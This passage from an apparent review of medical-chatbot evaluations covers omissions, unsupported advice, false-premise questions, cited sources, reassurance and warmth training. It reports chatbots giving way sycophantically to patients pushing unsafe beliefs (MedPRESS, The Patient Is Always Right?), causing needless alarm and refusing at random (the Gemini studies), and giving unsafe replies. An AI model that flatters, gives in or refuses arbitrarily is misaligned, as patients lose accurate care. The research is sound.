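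Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised trial with 101 physicians, who wrote better plans when they could use GPT-5.4. But they often left out appropriate actions that it had suggested, and they still scored below the best models working alone. If they had added all its suggestions to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either theirs or GPT-5.4's.

*IatroBench* (2026) also measures omission, on a scale from 0 to 4, and found that the same model can leave out little on one subject and a lot on another, a difference that a single omission rate could hide. GPT-5.2 scored between 0 and 2 in the ten published scenarios in which the first hour matters most. In one scenario about harm reduction (making a risky activity safer for someone who will do it anyway), it averaged 3.2 over five attempts. Claude Opus averaged 0 in the same scenario.

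### Why the results differ

The studies measured different things, which explains much of the disagreement between them.

| Test | Who gets the advice | Guidelines or reference works supplied | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE Bot experiment | Patient | No | Chinese guidelines for two diseases |
| AIPatient Arena | Simulated patient | No | Hospital prescriptions, with a model judge |
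| AMIE | Patient actor | Yes | Specialists' ratings and British guidelines |
| NOHARM | Doctor | Only to the clinical search tools | Ratings by three physicians per case |

Access to reference works seems to help. Both AMIE and the physicians improved on RxQA when they could look things up, and the clinical search tools made the fewest errors in NOHARM. But the gain was much smaller on the harder RxQA questions, at about 7 percentage points for AMIE compared with 21 on the easier ones.

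In AIPatient Arena, which scores both diagnosis and prescribing, newer models have improved less at prescribing. From GPT-4o to GPT-5.5, the diagnosis score rose from 2.69 to 3.55, while the medication score rose only from 3.43 to 3.53. ERNIE Bot's age is therefore a weaker reason to dismiss its prescribing errors than its diagnostic errors.

A doctor can fill gaps in a model's advice and reject bad recommendations. Patients are less able to do either, so NOHARM's error rates can't be applied to them. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites an evaluation in which physicians judged 5% to 13% of chatbots' replies to real patients' questions unsafe. This evaluation is closer to ordinary use, but its figures don't separate overuse from omission.

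The sharpest contrast is that ERNIE Bot recommended many unnecessary tests, while the errors in NOHARM were mostly omissions. The choice of standard explains this. In NOHARM, Wu and colleagues told their physicians to rate only medical harm to the patient and to ignore cost, so many wasteful actions fell in the uncertain range, where they slightly lower a model's precision but never count as harmful. A needless but harmless heart scan would count against a chatbot in the ERNIE Bot experiment but would probably not count as harmful in NOHARM. The ERNIE Bot standard is more accurate for a patient who has to pay for the scan.

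## Advice given without enough facts or evidence

A chatbot's recommendation is unsupported if the chatbot had no good reason to make it, even if the advice turns out to be right for the patient. Counting wrong tests and medicines, as Si and colleagues did with ERNIE Bot, misses unsupported advice that happens to be right. To find it, a reviewer has to check what information the chatbot had about the patient and where its medical claims came from.

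### What can be missing

Advice to the man with the stomach pain could lack support in four ways, and each calls for a different test:

| What is missing | Example | Test that can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| A fact about the patient | The chatbot recommends omeprazole before asking what else he takes | A simulated consultation, scored on what the model knew when it gave the advice |
| A correct medical claim | It tells him to drink milk to heal an ulcer, as doctors once advised | Review by physicians or comparison with current guidelines |
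| Support in the cited source | It cites an ulcer guideline for a dose that the guideline doesn't give | A check of each claim against the passage cited for it |
| A sound premise | He asks which antibiotic will cure his ulcer, and it names one, although nobody has found an ulcer or an infection | Questions that contain a known mistake |

Advice given without a necessary fact can still be right, so the omission is hard to see in the advice itself. Suppose 5% of the people who ask what to take for a headache should avoid ibuprofen because of an ulcer, kidney disease or another problem. A chatbot that recommends ibuprofen to everyone is right 95% of the time. If a researcher tests it on 20 randomly chosen patients, there is a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that all of them can take the drug. If only the final answer is scored, the chatbot would then get full marks, the same as a chatbot that asked about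 ulcers and kidney disease first.

Evaluators could use paired cases to test whether a chatbot gives advice without enough facts. For example, two simulated patients could send the same message about a headache when only one has an ulcer. If the chatbot tells both to take ibuprofen without asking any questions, it can't have taken the ulcer into account.

### HealthAdvice

Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, had physicians review chatbots' replies to 222 questions that people commonly type into a search engine, such as how to get rid of a headache. The dataset, called HealthAdvice, covers internal medicine, children's health and women's health almost equally. In late 2024 the team entered each question, with nothing added, on the public websites of four chatbots and collected 888 replies.

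Fifteen physicians rated the replies without knowing which chatbot had written them. They rated a reply "problematic" if it was worse than what a board-certified physician in the relevant specialty would write. They then labelled the faults: unsafe advice (which could harm a patient who acted on it), false or outdated content, missing information, missing history taking (the questions a doctor would have asked) or poor writing.

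The physicians found 21.6% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's replies problematic, 27.5% of Gemini 1.5 Flash's, 31.5% of GPT-4o's and 43.2% of Llama's. The share of unsafe replies ranged from 5% for Claude to just over 13% for GPT-4o and Llama.

Missing history taking was the most common fault, even though the physicians used that label only when the lack of questions spoiled the reply. Draelos and colleagues point out that almost none of the replies tried to find out more about the patient, and that a chatbot can still "get lucky" and write an acceptable answer. HealthAdvice therefore undercounts advice given without enough facts, because lucky guesses count as acceptable.

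The most serious examples have different causes. GPT-4o suggested water or diluted juice for a constipated baby without asking the baby's age, and water can kill a young infant. Gemini wrongly told a mother with herpes that she could feed her baby milk expressed from the affected breast, although herpes can kill a baby. GPT-4o accepted a pregnant woman's own diagnosis of sciatica (pain from a compressed nerve) and did not mention that back pain can be a sign of premature labour. Llama told the parent of a suicidal child to ask whether the child had a plan, but did not say to go to an emergency department if the answer was yes.

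These are possible outcomes of the advice, and nobody knows whether any patient was harmed. Only one physician rated each reply. In *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers’ Responses to Patient Inquiries* (2026), a study in Nigeria, clinicians agreed only moderately on whether health advice was safe (kappa 0.44 to 0.50), so a second rater would probably have changed some of the HealthAdvice verdicts. Draelos and colleagues didn't have doctors answer the same questions, so they have no measurement to support their expectation that physicians give unsafe answers far less than 5% of the time.

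The four chatbots mostly failed on different questions, and there were only nine that all four failed. A patient who asked a second chatbot would therefore often have received a better answer, but would have had no way of knowing which answer to follow.

### Newer models

The companies have since replaced all four models. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested three newer chatbots in July 2026 on 150 questions about breathing and the lungs, one third of which described emergencies. Two respiratory physicians rated every reply without knowing which chatbot wrote it, and a third settled their important disagreements.

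| | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable replies | 88.0% | 81.3% | 74.0% |
| Major safety errors | 3.3% | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| Major safety errors in emergencies | 8% | 14% | 22% |
| Consistent advice when asked twice | 94.0% | 89.3% | 84.7% |

These rates are similar to those from HealthAdvice. But Xiao and colleagues deliberately included many more emergencies than patients would normally ask about, so the similarity doesn't show that chatbots have stopped improving. The most common safety errors were delayed referral, false reassurance, and unsupported advice about prescription medicines or oxygen.

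Xiao and colleagues excluded 12 questions that contained too little clinical information, as well as questions about individual prescriptions that lacked context. This made the replies easier to grade, but it removed the questions on which a chatbot most needs to ask for more information. Even this recent test therefore reveals little about advice given without enough facts about the patient.

Researchers reported a more alarming figure in *BMJ Open* in April 2026. According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, they put 50 questions to each of five chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, and rated 30% of the answers somewhat problematic and 20% highly problematic. But they collected the answers in February 2025, and they wrote the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, which they acknowledge may have exaggerated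 the problem.

ScienceAlert reports that 32% of the chatbots' answers to open-ended questions were highly problematic, compared with 7% of their answers to closed ones. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on nutrition and athletic performance, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*.

Results from smaller tests in 2026 vary just as widely. *Performance evaluation of large language models in bladder cancer patient education Q&A* found no harmful advice in 100 replies, although two of the five chatbots often left out important information. In *Safety, accuracy, information quality, readability, and supportive communication of LLM-based chatbots*, which covers recurrent mouth ulcers, reviewers judged 16 of 150 replies potentially unsafe. A single rate of unsafe medical answers is hard to interpret without knowing which questions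 the chatbots were asked.

### The preformulation gap

Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, examined whether chatbots give advice before they have the facts. They use the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between a patient's vague or misleading first message and a medical problem clear enough to act on.

Physicians wrote four cases as short scripts of two to four messages. One begins "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning". The patient later mentions a "sugar problem", a skipped injection, belly pain, strange breathing and a plan to go to sleep. These facts suggest diabetic ketoacidosis, which needs urgent treatment.

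Three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic received every script twice, first with no instructions and then with a short instruction. The instruction was to ask the questions most likely to change the urgency before giving advice, correct unsafe plans, recommend a suitable level of care and write a summary for a clinician. The four cases gave 12 conversations under each condition, and in nine of each 12 the patient announced an unsafe plan.

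| | No instruction | With instruction |
|---|---|---|
| First reply gave home-care advice before any answer from the patient | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| First reply asked at least three questions about urgency | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Model corrected the patient's unsafe plan | 8 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Model wrote a summary for a clinician | 0 of 12 | 10 of 12 |

Without the instruction, all three models treated the vomiting as food poisoning or dehydration in their first reply, and none asked about long-term illness or medicines. For a sore calf that turned out to be a possible blood clot, all three first gave advice for a strained muscle. They were more careful when the first message was "chest hurt", which sounds dangerous by itself.

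The scripts reveal the diabetes whatever the model asks, so they can't show whether it would have found out by asking. In 12 further conversations, a simulated patient gave medical facts only when asked. The diabetes came out in one of three conversations without the instruction and in none of three with it. When the patient then mentioned the skipped insulin, as planned, every model recognised the danger, so the problem was a failure to ask rather than a lack of medical knowledge.

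The instruction told the models to ask before advising, so the fall from 9 to 0 mainly shows that they obeyed. The instruction didn't make them ask about the most important fact. The experiment is very small, with four cases and one run for each combination. The researchers wrote the cases, the instruction and the scoring rules themselves, and nobody scored the conversations blind. Hua and colleagues present it as a demonstration, and it can't show how often models advise real patients without enough facts.

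### Questions that rest on a mistake

A patient's question can mislead a chatbot even if the patient never argues with it. When a question rests on a false assumption, doctors often correct the assumption and answer a different question. For *MedRedFlag*, Sambara, Mishra and colleagues (2026) collected 1,103 such exchanges from a Reddit forum where verified clinicians answer patients. They tested five models on 100 of the questions and separately scored whether each reply corrected at least one false assumption and whether it still gave the advice that the patient had mistakenly asked for.

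| Model | Corrected a false assumption | Still went along with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78% | 60% |
| MedGemma 27B | 71% | 74% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50% | 74% |

The rows add up to more than 100% because many replies did both. In one example, a 67-year-old woman who takes insulin has a red toe and asks how to remove a splinter. She needs to see a doctor immediately, because infections spread quickly in diabetic feet. GPT-5 told her not to remove it herself if the toe was red, but then explained how to do it. This reply would get full marks under a rubric that rewards only the warning.

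Physicians examined ten replies in which GPT-5 corrected a false assumption. In three, the correction took up no more than 5% of the text. A worried patient could easily miss it and follow the reply's instructions.

Failure to spot false assumptions only partly explains why models go along with them. When Sambara and colleagues gave the models a list of the false assumptions in each question, Claude still went along with 33% of them and GPT-5 with 60%. Supplying passages from medical literature reduced these rates less, to 49% and 67%, and made both models less likely to correct the false assumptions. The passages may have led them to answer the question as the patient had asked it.

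Earlier models seem to have had more trouble noticing mistakes at all. *Cancer-Myth* (2025) found that no leading model corrected more than 30% of the false assumptions in cancer patients' questions. Cancer-Myth and MedRedFlag use different questions, so the difference between their results doesn't measure progress. MedRedFlag also includes only questions that clinicians thought contained a mistake, so a chatbot that doubted every patient would do well on it, even though it would dismiss people who had described their illness correctly.

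### Whether the source says so

A citation lets a reader check a medical claim only if the source exists and supports the claim. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information*, a 2026 study of questions about a skin condition, reports that the share of invented references ranged from 18.2% to 50.0% for ChatGPT and from 10.0% to 58.3% for DeepSeek. Claude gave no specific references for 70% of the questions, so it invented none for those answers, but readers had no sources to check.

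Even when a cited source is real, it often doesn't support the claim. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, cite an earlier audit, SourceCheckup, in which half or more of the models' responses were not fully supported by the web pages they cited. In their own test, they gave 14 models relevant sections of American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, and asked them to back every claim with an exact quotation. A program checked whether each quotation was in the guideline, and a model judge then decided whether the quotation supported every part of the claim. The judge agreed well with two of the researchers on a sample of 70 cases (kappa 0.81 and 0.86).

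| Model | Claims with an exact quotation | Claims the quotation fully supports | Claims supported after a search of the text supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Most failures were details missing from the quotation. For example, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a pregnant woman should hear about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day from the twelfth week to lower her risk of pre-eclampsia. The quotation supports the aspirin and the dose but doesn't mention the twelfth week. As the last column shows, the missing support was usually in the text the model had received, so the larger models' main weakness was choosing quotations. Telling the models that a quotation must cover every part of the claim helped most of them but didn't eliminate the problem.

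The test was easy because Zhang and colleagues wrote questions that the guidelines could answer. They caution that a claim supported by a guideline may still be wrong if the guideline is out of date. Even quoting a guideline perfectly doesn't supply missing facts about the patient.

### What the remedies cost

A model that lacks facts can ask for them before giving advice. However, somebody who leaves after reading a list of questions has received no help unless the reply also includes urgent warnings, as several did in the experiment by Hua and colleagues. The experiment had no harmless cases for comparison, so it doesn't show how many needless questions or visits the instruction to ask first would cause.

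A chatbot can also give conditional advice. In July 2026, Hua and colleagues sent the message about food poisoning to ChatGPT. It recommended sips of fluid, rest and bland food, then listed the people who should get urgent care that day, including anyone with "significant underlying medical conditions". It asked about such conditions only at the end. The list covers the patient with diabetes, but that patient has to keep reading while vomiting and realise that a "sugar problem" counts. Each added exception makes the reply longer and the important one easier to miss.

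Declining to answer can leave a patient worse off, even though it seems the safest choice. If the chatbot had told the man with the stomach pain only that it couldn't give medical advice, he would have kept taking ibuprofen. Some measures, including the safety score in MedConsultBench, miss this harm. In an early test of ChatGPT, *A vignette-based evaluation of ChatGPT’s ability*, 97% of replies to 96 cases were rated appropriate, yet 35% contained no recommendation. A reply counted as appropriate if it didn't explicitly violate a guideline, which a reply without advice is unlikely to do.

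Xiao and colleagues avoided this loophole by scoring complete refusals zero for accuracy, but their 900 replies included no complete refusals. The *BMJ Open* study found only two refusals in 250 answers. With current chatbots, caution more often leads to vague advice than to refusal. *A cross-sectional evaluation of Large Language Model answers to dental questions* (2026) found that an instruction to avoid harmful answers also made the advice less useful, because it gave patients less to act on.

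Refusals can also be arbitrary. In *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information* (2026), researchers asked Gemini each question three times in identical words. It refused some questions once, some twice and some all three times. A patient therefore can't judge whether a question is safe by whether Gemini answers it.

A chatbot can answer part of a question and hold back the rest until it has more facts. It could tell the man that it won't suggest a medicine until it knows what he already takes, ask him about his medicines and his stools, and tell him to go to an emergency department if his stools are black.

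## Reassurance, warmth and false comfort

A patient who asks a chatbot whether a pain could be cancer wants comfort as well as facts. Long before chatbots, researchers studied how doctors reassure patients, often those with back pain or other complaints without a clear cause. Their results suggest that a kind manner and a good explanation have different effects, so an evaluation should assess them separately.

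### Two kinds of reassurance

Affective reassurance works on a patient's feelings, through warmth, empathy and statements like "I don't think you should worry". Cognitive reassurance works on what the patient believes. The doctor explains the symptoms, explicitly rules out serious disease and discusses what will probably happen next. Telling the man with the stomach pain that "three weeks of ibuprofen often causes pain like yours" is cognitive reassurance.

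In *Cognitive and affective reassurance and patient outcomes in primary care*, Pincus, Holt and colleagues (2013) searched 16,059 abstracts for studies that measured both kinds of reassurance in real consultations and recorded how the patients did afterwards. They found only 16 that qualified.

| Outcome | Affective reassurance | Cognitive reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| Right after the visit | Better in three studies, worse in two | Better in eight studies |
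| Symptoms later | Worse or less improved in three studies | Improved in seven studies |
| Later use of health care | – | Lower in three studies |

A few studies found no link between cognitive reassurance and some of these outcomes, but Pincus and colleagues report none that linked it to a worse outcome. Their distinction between explanation and warmth comes from a model by Coia and Morley, who argue that warmth calms a patient quickly but wears off when the pain returns at home. They say an explanation still helps then, because the patient can use it without the doctor. They also think that patients who already feel calm have less reason to take in an explanation.

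The studies only observed what doctors did, so they can't prove that warmth harms patients. Doctors may comfort their sickest patients most, and those patients would do worse anyway. Two of the three studies that found worse symptoms adjusted for the patients' condition at the start, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. But in a later study of back pain, *Testing a Model of Consultation-based Reassurance and Back Pain Outcomes*, patients who received more generic reassurance felt better able to manage and had slightly less pain three months later. The case for explaining is therefore stronger than the case against warmth.

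Doctors also order tests to reassure patients, but the effect is disappointing. *‘No need to worry’*, which examines how general practitioners reassure people, reports that telling patients their test results are normal has had no effect on anxiety, reduced it briefly or even increased it. Randomised trials in patients unlikely to be seriously ill have found that tests do little to reduce worry. Testing may slightly reduce later visits, and Rolfe and Burton estimated that doctors have to test 20 such patients to prevent one visit. Structured teaching about back pain prevents one visit for every 17 patients taught, according to figures quoted by The Incidental Economist, a health policy blog. If a chatbot suggests a scan "for peace of mind", the scan probably won't reassure the patient.

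### What warranted reassurance needs

Reassurance starts with questions. *Patient-centered consultations for persons with musculoskeletal conditions* lists gathering data as the first of four components, ahead of building a relationship, generic reassurance and cognitive reassurance. When the man with the stomach pain asks whether his father's cancer began like this, he has told the chatbot that his stools are normal and that he hasn't vomited, but not yet whether he has lost weight or has trouble swallowing, which can both be signs of stomach cancer.

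It then has to state the risk accurately. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1 in 1,000 men with his symptoms has stomach cancer and his father's illness doubles the risk to 2 in 1,000. "Your family history raises your risk" and "cancer is still very unlikely" are both true, but either would mislead him without the other.

The reply also has to address what he is afraid of. *'No need to worry'* recommends that doctors explore and acknowledge patients' concerns, because very anxious patients often don't respond to simple reassurance. Telling this man that reflux is common wouldn't answer his question about cancer. Finally, he needs safety-netting, so that he knows which changes would mean the reassurance no longer applies.

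Different metrics can rate the same reply very differently. Suppose the doctor's recorded answer was, "This is probably gastritis from the ibuprofen. Take omeprazole, and go to hospital if your stools turn black." A chatbot writes, "I'm so sorry about your father. Of course you're frightened. Please don't worry, though. This is just gastritis from the ibuprofen, omeprazole will settle it, and you're going to be fine."

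The chatbot names three of the doctor's four medical entities and no others, so its entity F1 is 2 × 3 / (3 + 4), or 0.86. A rater might well give it 5 out of 5 for empathy. A rubric for warranted reassurance could look like this:

| Criterion | Points | Warm reply |
|---|---|---|
| Asks about warning signs not yet covered | +6 | 0 |
| States that his father's cancer raises his risk | +5 | 0 |
| Explains why another cause is likelier | +4 | +4 |
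| Names changes that need urgent care | +5 | 0 |
| Promises that nothing serious is wrong | −8 | −8 |

The warm reply scores −4 out of 20, or −0.2. A plainer reply reads, "Ibuprofen is a much likelier cause than cancer. Your father's illness does raise your risk, so tell your doctor about it. Have you lost weight or had trouble swallowing? Go to hospital at once if you vomit blood or your stools turn black." It contains six entities, two of which match the doctor's.

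| | Entity F1 | Empathy (1 to 5) | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm reply | 0.86 | 5 | −0.2 |
| Plain reply | 0.40 | 2 | 1.0 |

Two of the three scores are higher for the reply that could harm him. Starting the plain reply with "I'm sorry about your father" would not lower its rubric score, so a reply can be both warm and well founded. But an empathy rating can't distinguish such a reply from false comfort.

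### Why chatbots do well on empathy

Chatbots have scored well for empathy since early in their history. In a widely reported 2023 comparison in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, health professionals rated answers to patients' questions from a public forum. They found ChatGPT's answers more empathetic than those physicians had posted there.

*AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 studies of this kind. Howick, one of the reviewers, explains in *AI is beating doctors at empathy* (2025) that the raters did not know whether a person or a chatbot had written each reply. They rated the chatbots as more empathetic in 13 of the 15 studies, according to AusDoc's *We've built a system where AI provides the empathy*.

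These studies compared written replies, which favors chatbots. A busy doctor may type two sentences to a stranger, while a chatbot can easily add a sympathetic paragraph. In person, the same doctor could show concern through tone of voice and attention. The raters were also judging replies written to comfort someone else, and a high rating doesn't show that the comfort was justified.

Patients' accounts suggest they value more than a kind tone. In the diaries collected by Cao and colleagues, one woman had expected "a machine that only recites rigid rules" and came to feel that the model considered her feelings. Another participant wrote that friends offer kind words, whereas the model offers comfort and very specific advice. Many said that knowing what to expect made them less tense, which is close to what Pincus and colleagues call cognitive reassurance. But a patient can feel just as relieved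 by a wrong explanation as by a right one, and the diaries can't show which kind a patient received.

### Training models to be warm

A developer who wants a comforting chatbot may train it to sound warmer. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested whether this training also changes the content of a model's answers. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite the replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style without changing the meaning or facts. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies: two Llama models, a Mistral model, a Qwen model and GPT-4o itself.

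The original and warm versions answered questions from four tests, covering general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. On 500 medical exam questions, the warm models' error rate was 8.6 percentage points higher on average, the largest increase on any of the four tests. The researchers also added sentences to the questions in which the user expressed a feeling or a mistaken belief. These are the gaps between warm and original models across all four tests:

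| Added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A mistaken belief | 11.0 |
| A mistaken belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The paper's summary gives increases of 10 to 30 points, more than the average for plain questions. Even the smaller figure matters in a medical conversation. A frightened patient who writes "it's probably just something I ate, isn't it?" combines an emotion with a belief that may be wrong, and that combination produced the largest gap in the table.

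Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations for the warm models' higher error rates. Training of any kind can damage a model, so they trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. The warm models did about as well as before on general tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest Llama. The warm models wrote shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduced the average gap only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Instructing a model to be warm had a weaker and less consistent effect than training it to be warm.

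The experiment provides limited evidence about reassurance because it tested single questions with one correct answer, not consultations. The models also date from 2024, and companies may use training methods that protect accuracy better than those in the experiment. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists, though nobody yet knows whether that would preserve both qualities.

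In a smaller project, *Empathy by Design*, Umucu, Solis and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer people who care for relatives with dementia, and report gains in both factual accuracy and empathy. They taught the models to prefer one of two answers to the same question. The preferred answers were friendly, short and simple and recommended no medicines. The rejected ones had to be rude, technical and twice as long, and to prescribe medicines or supplements. The training changed tone and content together, so the result doesn't show what warmth does by itself. It seems to contradict Ibrahim and colleagues, but their experiment is the better test because they tried to change only the style.

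### When the patient pushes for a comforting answer

Sycophancy means agreeing with a user at the expense of the truth. It matters for reassurance because a patient who dreads a diagnosis may keep arguing until the chatbot agrees that nothing is wrong.

Joy and Farhan (2026), in *MedPRESS*, scripted 600 conversations in which a patient defends an unsafe belief over five messages, and ran them on 20 models. A physician reviewed the safe position for every case. A model judge marked a reply as unsafe if it supported the belief in any practical way, even with warnings attached. The rate of unsafe replies rose steeply once the patient started to argue:

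| Message | The patient's argument | Unsafe replies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | States the belief | 5.9% |
| 2 | "It was fine last time" | 58.5% |
| 3 | Friends and family agree | 39.0% |
| 4 | Articles, videos or posts agree | 73.4% |
| 5 | Demands that the model agree | 75.7% |

At the third message, 46.3% of the replies were too vague to count as either safe or unsafe, so the drop in unsafe replies there was not a recovery. The models did worst when patients resisted seeking care for worrying symptoms, giving at least one unsafe reply in 91% of those conversations. Across all topics, many unsafe replies mentioned the danger and then reassured the patient that waiting was acceptable.

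GPT-5.4-Mini did best, with 21.9% of its replies unsafe, but it gave an unsafe reply in half of its conversations. Telling the models not to be sycophantic lowered the average unsafe rate across all models from 58.0% to 43.9%. Most of the 20 models are small or old, and Joy and Farhan could not afford to test the largest commercial ones. The patient in MedPRESS is always wrong, so a model that contradicted every patient would get a perfect score.

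*Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) found much lower rates in 1.2 million trials with five models and 500 health questions. The models gave in 7.0% of the time when a user challenged a correct answer with a false claim. They accepted the false claim in 2.5% of trials when it was part of the first message. They gave in to 9.0% of challenges from users who claimed to be physicians, compared with 5.1% from ordinary people.

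The studies' designs explain much of the difference in their results. Ping and colleagues challenged each answer once, used mostly factual questions such as how many people have a disease, and counted only a switch to the false claim as a failure. Joy and Farhan applied pressure four times, asked about decisions on care, and also counted half-hearted permission as a failure. Their design is closer to a conversation with a frightened patient who is looking for a reason to stay at home.

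The studies' results on outside evidence also seem to conflict. In the larger experiment, citing invented research after the model had answered made the model less likely to give in, perhaps because it examined the citation. In MedPRESS, unsafe agreement rose sharply when patients cited articles and videos. But by then the models had already faced two rounds of pressure and had often agreed once, so it is unclear how much the articles and videos contributed.

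The most current evidence comes from *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine models, including those behind the free versions of Claude and ChatGPT. Each model read a complete case written in the first person and listed five possible diagnoses. A simulated patient then insisted on a particular wrong diagnosis for three messages without adding any medical facts, so any change in a model's diagnosis was a response to the conversation.

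On average, the models adopted the patient's wrong diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% when it resembled the correct one. In those conversations, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the wrong diagnosis 10.7% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 15.7%. These figures understate how easily the models changed their diagnoses, because the models often switched to a third diagnosis instead of the patient's. GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of these conversations and Claude Sonnet 5 in 29.5%.

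When a patient expressed only mild doubt, without naming any disease, the models changed their leading diagnosis in 65% of conversations on average. On the exam cases, every model became less accurate after the patient pressed a wrong belief, and the two commercial models each lost about 12 percentage points when that belief was close to the truth. Reconsidering after an objection can still be sensible if the first answer was weak. Manoranjan and colleagues had switched off the models' thinking modes, so the results may differ for users who turn them on.

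### Needless alarm

Sycophancy can frighten people as well as comfort them. In the same experiment, the models most often adopted the beliefs of simulated patients who claimed to have a rare disease that doctors had dismissed, doing so in 43% of those conversations.

Manoranjan and colleagues open with a case from *The New York Times*. A chatbot reinforced an elderly leukaemia patient's false belief that he had a rare complication and that his doctor's treatment would make it worse. He refused the treatment, changed his mind too late, and died of the cancer. Exaggerating a danger is therefore not always safer than understating it.

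Needless alarm is usually less dramatic. Guo, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that overcautious replies harm people with health anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), who may check their bodies or seek reassurance again and again. Two of the researchers have or had OCD, and they wrote 21 questions based on their own past, present or hypothetical worries. They put the questions to three chatbots in August 2025 and labelled the replies:

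| Replies out of 21 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 | Qwen-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged that the risk was low | 13 | 20 | 21 |
| Told the user directly not to worry | 5 | 11 | 12 |
| Suggested an unnecessary medical visit | 11 | 4 | 0 |

One user asked about rabies because a dog had passed close by and might have touched him. Gemini told him to treat any skin exposed to saliva and to contact medical authorities immediately, although he had not mentioned any saliva. The other two chatbots told him that his risk was very low. None of the three replies addressed the possibility that he was asking out of anxiety.

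The numbers are only a rough guide. One of the people who wrote the questions also labelled the replies, and a second rater checked ten of them, with moderate agreement (average kappa 0.53). The questions all concern small risks, so a chatbot that dismissed every symptom would score well. Guo and colleagues leave this opposite failure, false reassurance, to other tests.

They also treat advice to watch for symptoms as a fault when the risk is tiny, which conflicts with ordinary safety-netting. A user who got water in his nose in the shower feared infection with a deadly amoeba. Gemini called the risk extremely low, then told him to monitor himself and get help immediately if symptoms appeared. Most people would ignore that advice, but somebody with OCD might check for symptoms for days. A warning is worth giving when the danger is plausible enough to justify the worry the warning causes.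 The man with the stomach pain, for example, needs to know about black stools, because bleeding is a realistic complication of an ulcer.

Even justified reassurance can be unhelpful if a patient keeps asking for it. One user asked about chest pain that doctors had judged harmless more than 20 times. The doctors had also advised the user to stop seeking reassurance. GPT-5 rated the risk of an emergency as low, advised against going to an emergency department and suggested ways to manage the anxiety, including seeing a therapist. It also explained what to do about new or severe symptoms. GPT-5 used the doctors' findings, whereas Gemini gave a general suggestion to see a provider if worried.

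### Few tests measure reassurance directly

Few benchmarks measure whether a chatbot reassures people when reassurance is warranted and holds back when it isn't. The labels used by Guo and colleagues are among the closest attempts, but they cover only whether it reassures when it should. Xiao and colleagues covered the opposite error by recording false reassurance as a safety error in their test of questions about the lungs.

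Some tests instead score how well a model refrains from giving advice. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) includes a case in which a teacher found a lump near her collarbone three weeks ago. She has an appointment and asks for company in her fear, not solutions. GPT-4.1 scored 9.0, while the newer GPT-5 scored 4.5. Withholding advice suits this woman because a doctor will soon examine the lump. If she had no appointment, it could delay a diagnosis, so the score is useful only alongside a check that the patient is getting care.

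Paired cases, as suggested for unsupported advice, would test reassurance more directly. Two patients could ask whether a headache is a brain tumour, when only one of them would, if asked, report a new weakness in one arm. Evaluators could then report two rates:

false reassurance = dangerous cases told not to worry / all dangerous cases

needless alarm = harmless cases told to fear something serious / all harmless cases

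A chatbot that reassures everybody would have a false reassurance rate of 100% and a needless alarm rate of 0%, and one that alarms everybody would have the reverse. Only a chatbot that asks about the arm could do well on both measures. Sounding kind would earn no credit on this test, unlike on an empathy rating.

Even this test would cover only what the chatbot writes. Pincus and colleagues consider patients reassured only when their thoughts, understanding or behaviour change. To find out whether a chatbot's explanation has that effect, researchers have to follow the people who read it.

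## What happens when real people do the talking

A test with a simulated patient ends when the model has given its advice, and somebody then grades the transcript, so the patient never has to decide anything. Real people choose what to tell the chatbot, and then have to understand its advice and act on it. Two studies published in 2026 followed people through these steps. In one, members of the British public used chatbots to judge invented illnesses. In the other, patients in Boston talked to a chatbot before seeing a doctor about real illnesses.

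### The Oxford experiment

For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024. Each participant read a scenario written as if it were happening to them. In one, they were a 20-year-old student who got a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. The text included details of the student's life and medical history that were unrelated to the headache, so participants had to work out what mattered.

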